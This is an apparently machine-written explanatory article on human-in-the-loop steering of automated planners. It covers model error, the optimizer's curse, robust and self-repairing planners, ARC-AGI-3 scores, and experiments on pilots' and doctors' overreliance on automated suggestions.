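# Human-in-the-loop control of automated planners in unanticipated situations and against new adversary tactics

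## The planner, the operator and the claim to be tested

An automated planner is software that searches for the sequence or assignment of actions that scores best on an objective while respecting a set of constraints. Planners route delivery vans, schedule telescope observations and draft evacuations. They can compare far more combinations than a person could, but the plan they return is best only according to the description of the world that their designers supplied. When the world, the goal or an opponent departs from that description, the plan may be a poor one. A common safeguard is human-in-the-loop control, in which a person, the operator, can notice the mismatch and steer the planner to a different plan before anyone carries out the first one.

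### The parts of a planner

A bakery has one van and must supply six shops before opening time. Its planning software works from a *model*, a description of the world made up of a road map, a driving time for each road, the size of the van and the size of each order. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize, here the total driving time. The *constraints* are that every shop gets its bread by seven and the van never carries more than it can hold. The *solver* is the procedure that searches through the possible routes. Six shops can be visited in 720 different sequences and ten shops in more than 3.6 million, so the bakery leaves the job to software.

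Most planning problems of this sort fit one general form:

maximise f(x) subject to x ∈ X

Here x is a candidate plan, f(x) is its score, and X is the set of feasible plans, meaning those that meet every hard constraint. Minimising driving time is the same as maximising its negative. A plan may break a soft constraint, such as a preference for avoiding the ring road, but a stated penalty then lowers f(x). If no plan meets all the hard constraints, X is empty and the problem is infeasible.

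Both f and X come from the model rather than the actual roads, so the solver can run without error and still return a route through a street closed that morning for a market.

When a task has several steps, the model must also describe what has to be true before each action and what the action changes. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of putting out a fire, which in the model requires an available fire engine. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal.

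That picture relies heavily on the model. In the conference tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015) list the assumptions behind what they call the canonical view of planning: the action descriptions are complete, the preferences are fully specified, every object in the world is known up front, and planning happens once. Tate, in *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, adds the assumption that only the actions in the plan change the environment, which fails when there is an opponent. Many designers include an opponent in the model, but only with the tactics they thought of. From here on, a situation is unanticipated when the model leaves out its relevant features or gets them wrong.

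### Replanning

Plans also go out of date for ordinary reasons, such as the van getting a puncture or a shop doubling its order. Replanning means computing a new plan after the situation, the goal or the constraints have changed. Tate recommends a style of planning in which software monitors execution against the events the plan predicts. A deviation signals the need to replan, often before the problem becomes serious.

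The simplest method is to update the inputs and run the solver again. Allen and Ferguson (2002), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, argue that this serves people badly, because a new optimum may rearrange the whole plan after every small change, and the person working with it loses track. They ask for plan stability, meaning that a new constraint should change the plan as little as possible. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, describe an earlier system from the same laboratory that already worked roughly this way, a planning assistant for routing trains between North American cities. When the user adds a condition, such as passing through a particular city, the software works out which route the condition concerns, adds it, drops softer conditions if necessary (such as a preference for avoiding congested cities), and looks for a new route close to the old one.

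Replanning handles only the changes that reach the model. If the solver receives a report that the bakery's van is twenty minutes late, it can compute a new route from the van's present position, but it still uses the same map. If that map shows the market street as open when it is closed, the new plan may send the van straight back to that street.

### Where the person stands

Writers on automation commonly distinguish three positions for the human. A person *in the loop* has to act before the plan goes ahead. A person *on the loop* watches a system that proceeds without permission, and can interrupt it. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system plans and acts with nobody placed to stop it. The first two differ in practice when the operator does nothing, whether through inattention, doubt or absence, because the plan then waits if the operator is in the loop and proceeds if the operator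 is on the loop.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Kambhampati and Talamadupula apply the term human-in-the-loop planning even to a robot that only plans its movements to keep out of people's way. The positions also shift over time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of software agents that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, describes a long shift from people taking part in every step towards people supervising and setting policy. According to the study, most such agents either wait for the user to notice a problem or ask for input only when they cannot proceed.

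An operator in the loop can have quite different powers, which people often conflate when they argue about oversight. The most limited is *approval or veto*, where the operator can only accept or reject the plan. A veto blocks a bad plan but does not provide a good one. If nothing else changes, the formula above still has the same best solution, so a second run will return the rejected plan unless the software excludes it or the search is partly random.

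*Steering* goes further. The operator changes the planning problem, often by adding a constraint, and the solver works out the details of a new plan. Allen and Ferguson's account of their prototype for evacuating a fictitious island ahead of a hurricane shows why it matters exactly what the operator changes. "Don't send the truck to Abyss" changes the plan but keeps the goal, so the software must find another way to fetch the people in the town of Abyss. "Forget about the people at Abyss" also cancels the truck journey, but it does so by deleting the goal, so the residents are not evacuated.

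*Taking over by hand* means setting the planner aside, as when the bakery's driver switches off the navigation and goes by memory. This can be the right response, especially when the model is so wrong that no constraint will fix it. But the driver must then do the whole search alone, with all the deadlines and roads, and for a fleet of vehicles or a large evacuation that may be more than anyone can manage. Steering is appealing because it could combine the person's knowledge of the odd fact with the machine's capacity to handle everything else.

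### Supervisory control and mixed-initiative planning

This idea draws on two research traditions. The older is *supervisory control*, which grew out of engineering and the study of human operators. Its founding analogy is an office in which a supervisor gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, credits the analogy to a 1967 paper by Ferrell and Sheridan. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the field at length in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which covers the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators.

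In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop". This means that it senses the results of its own actions and corrects them without waiting for anyone, as an autopilot does when it measures the heading and moves the rudder. Sheridan and Hennessy, who set out this definition, give as their simplest example the lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. As defined above, the attendant is on the loop, since the doors close if the attendant does nothing.

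They also describe a cycle of five activities for the supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Small adjustments happen continually within monitoring, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. In an intermediate loop, the supervisor intervenes and then gives new instructions. Steering a planner belongs in this loop.

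In the same report, Sheridan and Hennessy write that people at the time believed the human supervisor to be far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances, for most complex technological processes. They attribute this partly to engineers' inability to write down the criteria and equations for such circumstances. They were reporting expert opinion about the computers of the early 1980s, not a measurement, and the workshop also concluded that supervisory control is vulnerable to errors in the human decisions it depends on.

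*Mixed-initiative planning* came later, from artificial intelligence. Kambhampati and Talamadupula date the first significant interest to the 1990s, under a planning programme of the US defence research agency ARPA and at NASA. Ferguson and colleagues define it as planning in which person and system take part in a dialogue on roughly equal ground, each doing what it does best. The person typically knows the high-level goals, as well as principles that are hard to quantify, and the computer keeps track of the details. Their system settles on a goal, gathers constraints and produces a concrete solution as early as it can. The user then accepts or criticises the solution, and each criticism returns the process to the constraints.

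One recorded session illustrates the cycle. The user wanted to send a train from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the system prompted for a route. The user named Charleston and Pittsburgh. The system drew a route that also ran through Cincinnati and warned that construction there was delaying traffic. The user switched to Charleston and Buffalo, and the system redrew the route. Earlier in the session, the system had warned of a five-hour delay at Toledo, which the user accepted without telling the system why.

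More than 100 people used TRAINS-95, but it is weak evidence that operators improve on planners, because Ferguson and colleagues deliberately weakened the route-finder so that users would have to intervene. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it chose among the possible routes at random. They say a perfect route-finder would have been easy to build for so simple a problem. They argue that a person is still needed because, in realistic settings, nobody can specify the initial situation completely and the user's goals change as the plan takes shape. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) reaches a similar view from a study of people planning trips, and recommends that planning tools treat constraints and preferences as evolving and let users revisit them.

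There are two reasons to involve a person in automated planning. The first is that the planner searches badly. Kambhampati and Talamadupula say that at least some of the 1990s interest in human involvement came from this, with the human as a "crutch" for slow software, and much of the field then spent some fifteen years making planners faster. The second is that the planner lacks information, which more speed can't fix. The safeguard examined here is based on this second reason.

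Vadlamudi and colleagues give another reason for keeping the human in control of the plan, which is that the human may have to answer for it and its results. Their system, RADAR, reverses the usual roles. Fire and police commanders make the plan, and the automated planner alerts them to missing resources or unreachable goals. Responsibility may be a sound reason for giving someone the final say, but it does not imply that the plan will be better.

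The tradition has since spread to plans written by language models. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) used a questionnaire in which participants chose among four ways to change such a plan: general text comments, comments on one part, editing by hand, and editing with a language model's help.

### The safeguard as an argument

Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) give a version of the claim in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*. Planning models may be incomplete, so plans can fall short of their objectives, especially in unanticipated situations. People are good at recognising unusual situations and adapting to them, so they may be able to help by adding their knowledge to the planner as constraints while it is in use, without changing the underlying model.

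The conclusion follows only if several things happen in the particular case. Suppose that the bakery's planner sends the van down the High Street, and that a market has closed it. The operator rescues the delivery if five conditions hold:

1. **The operator notices that the plan is wrong.** The route on the screen looks like any other morning's route, and someone has to see that today it will fail.
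2. **The operator knows something relevant that the planner lacks.** Here it is the market. This condition concerns the planner as much as the person: with a live feed of road closures in the model, the operator's knowledge would add nothing.
3. **The operator can state it in terms the planner accepts.** "It's market day" is no use to software that takes only road segments and times. Somebody has to turn the remark into a ban on certain segments between certain hours.
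4. **The planner gives back a plan that is better in the world.** A different plan is not enough, since the detour may run through a street that the market has filled with parked cars. The planner's own score cannot settle the matter either, because the score comes from the model that is in doubt.
5. **All of this happens in time.** The clock runs from the moment the mismatch could first be seen to the last moment at which another route would still get the bread there by seven.

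The conditions apply to an operator who steers the planner. An operator who can only veto plans does not need the third and fourth conditions to hold, but ends up with no delivery plan. An operator who takes over by hand does not need them either, but must then find a workable route unaided.

For steering, the safeguard fails if any one of the five fails. If the software offers no way to mark a road as closed, a driver who has known about the market for years and spots the mistake with an hour to spare is no better off than a newcomer.

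## What makes a situation unanticipated

An operator can improve on a plan only with relevant information that the planner lacks. Uncertainty alone doesn't give the operator that advantage. If the bakery's model includes a 20% chance of rain and how much rain slows each road, the planner can account for both wet and dry mornings. The van may still arrive late in a downpour, but the planner had already considered that case.

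In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a planner assigned flights to uncrewed aircraft that had to photograph ships. Participants learned that fog covered part of the map, but the designers had left fog out of the planner's model entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability.

Such gaps follow from how designers write these models. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a framework for software agents that encounter novelties, represents a planner's knowledge as finite sets of known entities, known predicates, symbolic states and known actions. Entities are things such as aircraft and ships, and predicates are statements that can be true or false of them ("aircraft 1 is at cell (4,3)"). The preconditions and effects of each action use only the known predicates. If no predicate describes fog, then no state can contain fog and no action can require its absence, so a plan will avoid fog only by luck.

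### Five kinds of departure

A situation can depart from the planner's model in several ways:

1. A value lies outside the range the designers assumed. The model has a flying time for every leg, but one aircraft meets a strong headwind and takes far longer.
2. A variable is missing, as with the fog.
3. An action is missing. The bakery's driver could park at the edge of the market and carry the trays to the shop on foot, but the model contains only driving.
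4. The goal has changed. One of the shops rings to say that it is catering a wedding and needs its bread before anyone else.
5. An opponent has changed. The model treats the ships as objects that move along a course, and one of them turns out to carry missiles that can destroy an aircraft.

These categories can overlap. The armed ship is also a case of a missing variable, since the model has no way to mark a ship as hostile. Whether an event counts as a departure depends on what the model includes, not on how rare the event is. Even a market held every Thursday is unanticipated if the map omits it, whereas a planner may have a once-in-a-century storm in its model.

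The remedy depends on the kind of unanticipated situation. An operator can correct a bad flying time by typing in a better one. A missing action is much harder to handle by steering, at least if steering means adding constraints, because a constraint removes plans from the feasible set X, and the plan in which the driver walks was never in X.

### The planner's model and the world it runs in

Singh and colleagues make the gap precise by using two models. Both are Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a task in which actions can have uncertain results. The planner has the base model

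Π = (S, A, P, R, γ)

Here S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. From Π the planner computes a policy π, which names an action for every state in S. The policy then runs in a larger model

Π′ = (S′, A′, P′, R′, γ′), where S ⊆ S′ and A ⊆ A′

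Π′ stands for the actual operating environment. It contains every state and action of Π and possibly more. A good policy earns a high total of γ′ᵗR′ over the time steps t, so its success depends on rewards and probabilities the planner never had.

When a variable is missing, we can interpret the condition S ⊆ S′ by treating the old states as those in which that variable has its usual value, here "no fog". The foggy states are the extra ones in S′, and π has no entry for them. The planner's software cannot distinguish a foggy state from the otherwise identical clear one, so it carries out the action π assigns to the clear state and tries to take the photograph.

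In this notation, each of the five departures is a change to S, A, P, R or the objective. A wrong value changes P or R but not S or A. Adding a missing variable enlarges S, and adding a missing action enlarges A. A changed goal alters R or the objective. A changed opponent usually alters P, because a model with only one decision-maker must represent the opponent's behaviour as part of how the world responds.

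No planner can solve this problem in general. Singh and colleagues give an extreme reason: nothing in the definition ties the two models together, so Π could describe a shipping port and Π′ a manufacturing line. But the difficulty remains when the models are similar. Suppose the market is on the High Street one morning and on Mill Street another, and nothing else differs. The bakery's planner has the same Π on both mornings, so it has no basis for choosing different routes. If every quick route uses one of those streets, whichever route it picks will be bad on one of the mornings.

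If P′ and R′ differ only slightly from P and R, the best policy for Π may still do well in Π′, though it may no longer be the best. This is why planners with imperfect models are useful.

The human contributes partial knowledge of Π′. Singh and colleagues have the operator supply a new initial state I′ and a new objective O′. The planner still uses Π, but with I′ and O′ in place of the original initial state and objective, and the aim is a policy that achieves the original objective in Π′. In the fog case, the operator can rule out photographs in the two foggy cells without having to describe fog to the planner. Singh and colleagues do not let the operator rewrite the actions or their effects, both because they believe that editing a model under time pressure would be difficult and error-prone and because the restriction lets designers treat the planner as a black box.

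This account assumes that part of the safeguard already works, because it takes for granted that the operator knows about the unexpected event and can judge how well the current plan would cope with it. Partial knowledge can also mislead the operator. An operator who has heard about the fog but not about the armed ship may send an aircraft out of the fog and into the ship's range.

### Why optimisation makes model error worse

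Small errors in a planner's model don't even out in the plans it produces, because the planner chooses plans by their estimated value. Suppose each plan has a true value μ, and the model gives an estimate V that is right only on average. The planner picks the plan with the highest V. A plan is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated, so the chosen plan's estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that people in decision analysis and management science did not understand it well.

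Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan with the highest true value μ. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate V, so V(c) is always at least V(b). V(b) equals μ(b) on average, so the average of V(c) is at least μ(b), which is at least μ(c) because b is the best plan. On average, then, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher whenever the errors can affect which plan is chosen.

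The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. For the bakery, a similar case would be three routes that each take 60 minutes, with estimates that are typically off by 10. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which averages about 51.5 minutes, but the drive still takes 60.

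The gap widens with the number of options. With the same errors, it is about 15 minutes for ten equally good routes, about 20 for thirty, and about 32 for a thousand. Real routes share roads, so their errors overlap and the true gap will be smaller. Still, a solver that compares more plans has more chances to find one that looks better in the model than it is.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options are not equally good. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options at increasing distances from each other, with distances and disappointments both measured in standard deviations of the error.

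| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A mistake in the original simulation made the problem look much milder than it is. At a distance of one, the 2006 paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54.

An overestimated plan can still be a good choice. If the three routes all take an hour, the bakery can pick any of them, and the harm comes from promising bread by a time the van can't meet. The choice suffers when the errors favour some plans over others, as they do when a feature is missing. The market slows every route along the High Street but doesn't lower their scores, while the estimates for other routes stay correct.

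Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical. In the simplest version, with normal distributions,

adjusted estimate = m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the typical value for plans of this sort, τ is the true spread among plans, and σ is the size of the error. If routes typically take 60 minutes, with a true spread of 5 and an error of 10, then k is 0.2 and a predicted time of 45 minutes is corrected to 57. The method works well when the size of the error is known, but a designer who has never heard of the market has no reason to give the High Street a larger σ than any other street.

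The curse gives an operator a reason to check the planner's highest-scoring plan most carefully. If the operator forbids that plan, the replacement is the highest-scoring of the remaining plans, so its score is also likely to be too high.

### Planning for uncertainty in advance

None of this proves that a person has to be involved. Designers can build planners that do not rely on a single set of numbers. In *stochastic optimisation*, they supply probabilities for the possible states of the world, written ω, and the planner maximises the average score:

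maximise E[f(x, ω)] subject to x ∈ X

In *robust optimisation*, they supply a set U of possible values without any probabilities. The planner looks for the plan whose worst score over that set is as good as possible:

maximise (the minimum of f(x, u) over all u in U) subject to x ∈ X

Suppose one of the bakery's routes uses an underpass and takes 40 minutes when the underpass is dry and 70 when it floods. The ring road takes 50 minutes in any weather. If the chance of a flood is 20%, the underpass route averages 46 minutes and the stochastic planner chooses it. The robust planner chooses the ring road because its worst case is 50 minutes rather than 70.

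Robust planning is a strong objection to the argument about missing concepts, because the planner does not need to know the cause of a delay. The designers can specify that any two streets may take up to half an hour longer than usual, and the planner will then look for a route that still arrives in time. That route works whether the delay comes from a market, a burst pipe or a film crew, even though the model contains none of these, and nobody has to notice the problem on the day.

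A route protected against any two delays will probably be slower on ordinary mornings, and if the designers allow for too many things going wrong at once, there may be no plan that handles them all. U can also cover only quantities already in the model. In the planner's deterministic model for the surveillance tasks, a photograph taken from the right cell always succeeded, so generous margins on flying times would not have helped with the fog.

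### Planners that repair their own models

Software can also wait for the departure to happen and then correct the model. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded such work through its SAIL-ON programme, which sought systems that could detect and adapt to novelties they had not met in training. HYDRA, a planning agent from that programme, compares the events its model predicts with those it observes, and treats a large difference as a sign of novelty. It then searches for a small change to the model that would have made it predict what happened, and plans again with the changed model. In one test task, balancing a pole on a moving cart in simulation, HYDRA recovered quickly from changes to quantities already in its model, such as the strength of gravity.

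Model repair therefore works well when a value falls outside the assumed range, and no operator has to enter the new number. It could also partly handle some missing variables. If fog kept spoiling photographs in two cells, a planner with no variable for fog could mark those cells as useless, which would be enough for that day. But the repair would come only after a few failed photographs or, in the case of the armed ship, after the loss of an aircraft.

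For larger gaps, researchers have combined planning with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Examples include *RAPid-Learn* and *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), and *NovelGym* (2024) provides environments for testing such hybrids. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, the planner outlines a plan using its symbolic actions, and the agent trains on a single task before it encounters up to five novelties. The environments are small (in one, the agent has to deal with a light switch and a door). Each learning cycle consists of five attempts of 100 steps. These 500 steps are easy to run in a small test environment, but a bakery with a seven o'clock deadline would not have time for them.

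The case for self-adapting planners is therefore strongest where failures do little harm and evidence of a mismatch arrives quickly, and weakest where the system cannot recover from a first failure. Changed goals pose a different problem because they may not produce a mismatch at all. The shop with the wedding has changed nothing on the roads, so the van would complete its round exactly as predicted.

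### Whether people still adapt better

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that humans are "far superior" at recognising unusual situations and adapting to them. This was their premise, and their experiment could not have tested it because the participants received the news about the fog and the planner did not. A fair test would put people and machines in the same unfamiliar situation with the same information.

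ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, comes closer to that. At each step, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that people with no instructions and no earlier experience of the games solved all 135 environments.

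When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the 2021 claim still seemed to hold. Zeng and colleagues give the best verified launch score as 0.51%, while The Decoder's first report gave 0.37%. By July, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's next flagship model.

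These percentages do not measure the share of games solved. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

and later levels carry more weight. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so 100% represents a good player rather than an average one. Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than that player would score 63%. A system that needed ten times as many would score 1%. The very low launch scores therefore partly reflect waste as well as failure, and by September the remaining gap could have been one of efficiency.

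The score also depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it can carry over from one step to the next. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with the earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Standard harness is fairer for measuring progress over time, but the higher score is more relevant to what a deployed system could do, because a deployed planner would be set up to keep its reasoning.

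ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That figure deserves some caution because *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, and ARC Prize confirmed the result. TecStudio does not say which harness the model used, so this score can't be directly compared with the 62.7%.

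The way these systems succeed is directly relevant to the gap between Π and Π′. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes this procedure explicit. The language model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, plans inside it, and revises it when a prediction fails. They report a score of about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and they reran the weaker games with another model and kept the better score, which raises the total. Even so, in both cases the software builds a model with new concepts in it, which the planner in the fog experiment could not do.

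General adaptability of this kind differs from skill that engineers can build in for a particular task. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Like that harness, many fielded planners are closely fitted to one task. A language model's score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how a conventional route planner or flight scheduler would behave in unusual conditions.

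The games also don't reproduce the conditions in which operators work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports ARC Prize's warning that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, so a single experiment can settle a question. The player can also try something just to see what happens. Players of ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the rules, but nobody changes the rules to make them lose. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that an earlier generation of game-playing algorithms reached superhuman performance by exploiting regularity, which nature and the adversary disrupt in military tasks.

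Results from robotics suggest that much can go wrong between understanding a scene and acting in it. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The models had five practice runs per task, then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It made no errors on several tasks, including playing a toy piano, but none of the nine models put any laundry into the washing machine, and grasping objects was a persistent problem. In a separate trial, researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The article gives no human scores, so the results don't show how the models compare with people.

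The claim that humans are far better at adapting is no longer true in general. It may still be true of some planners, especially those with a fixed vocabulary, and in settings where experiments use a lot of time or resources. But the operator's more durable advantage is access to information. The person who answers the telephone knows about the wedding, and the person who reads the intelligence report knows about the fog before an aircraft wastes a photograph. A system built around a general language model could receive the same call or report, and the operator would then need other information to keep that advantage.

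## Whether the operator notices that the plan is wrong

The person who answers the phone at the bakery may know that a market has closed the High Street and still approve a route along it. The screen shows a line on a map and an arrival time, but not that the arrival time depends on the High Street taking four minutes. To notice the problem, the operator has to work back from the route to that assumption and compare it with what they know about that morning.

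Operators also have to judge whether a false assumption matters. Many of the assumptions in a planner's model are slightly wrong on any given day, usually without consequence. A closed street on the far side of town, for example, makes no difference to a van that isn't going there. A false assumption matters when it makes the chosen plan worse than some other plan, and a display that shows only one plan gives the operator little help with that comparison.

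### The flight-planning experiments

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how well experts notice a planner's mistakes. They gave 30 airline pilots a planner with a known flaw and asked them to reroute airborne aircraft that were heading for thunderstorms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. About half of each three-hour session was training on the software.

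All the pilots could see the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and the software calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and times.
- **Constraints on request.** The pilot could also set a maximum level of turbulence, a maximum level of precipitation and a destination, and ask for the shortest route within those limits. This is steering in the sense used here.
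- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of those tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start, using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

The planner was flawed because it treated the forecast as fact. It counted a route that just missed a storm's predicted position as clear of the storm, however uncertain the prediction was. Every pilot knows that forecasts can be wrong, so the participants only had to apply what they already knew to notice the flaw.

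The third of the four cases tested this. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the default limits produced an eastern route that ran between two severe thunderstorms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged across the route. Layton and colleagues chose the case because the suggestion was poor. A western route was safer, and the planner would find it if the pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation.

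The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, for this case and for the first case, in which everybody flew north of a storm.

| | Sketching only | Constraints on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 1: chose the planner's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
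| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In Case 1, all the chosen routes were reasonable, so the planner's users made no mistake, but the software affected what they looked at. Pilots who sketched their routes had to choose each leg separately. At one waypoint, they zoomed in to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue round the storm. They could then see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 18 looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine.

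The pilots who accepted the bad route in Case 3 had considered alternatives, but they judged them more severely than the suggested route. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out an alternative in another direction. Several drew the western route and rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They then went back to the suggested eastern route because it was the only one left, without asking how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

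Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Before the experiment, they had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they admit they failed to see that this applied to the storm in Case 1.

With groups of ten, the difference between one and four bad choices is weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time if the software version had no effect. The differences in Case 1 are much harder to attribute to chance. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) draw on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and conclude that a computer's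 suggestion can change how people assess the situation and the alternatives if they see it early in their own thinking.

Pilots also chose poor routes without the planner. In Case 2, a northern route had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. In Case 3, one sketching-only pilot went so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route with no suggestion from the computer, because he picked the best-looking next waypoint each time and never compared whole routes.

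### Vigilance, lost awareness and automation bias

Research on automation describes several ways a supervisor can miss a fault. People often conflate them, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, argues that designers automate tasks because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, including rare emergencies. The operator must also monitor a system that nearly always works. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

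Bainbridge's most direct objection to relying on a human monitor is that if the computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person can't verify those decisions as they are made. She concludes that the monitor has an impossible task and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

This conclusion may be too strong for planners. A bakery operator can't confirm that a route is the best one possible, but can tell that it is wrong by recognising that one street on it is closed. This takes local knowledge and no search through other routes. Bainbridge's objection is stronger when the fault has no such visible sign, as when slightly wrong driving times make the whole route mediocre.

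*Loss of awareness* is a failure to understand the current situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. "Out of the loop" describes a state of mind, so someone who has to approve every plan may still be out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and found that people kept more awareness when they had more control.

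Brandt, Russell and colleagues write in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* that automated aircraft systems are often brittle and rarely degrade gracefully, so they help when all goes well but leave the person out of the loop when they fail. A planner with a false assumption may be even harder to supervise, because it doesn't fail visibly and nothing prompts the operator to start paying attention.

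*Automation bias* is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. People who have it may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. It can affect even people who are alert and understand the situation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. The trial was small, but it suggests that training people to evaluate AI output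 critically doesn't remove the bias.

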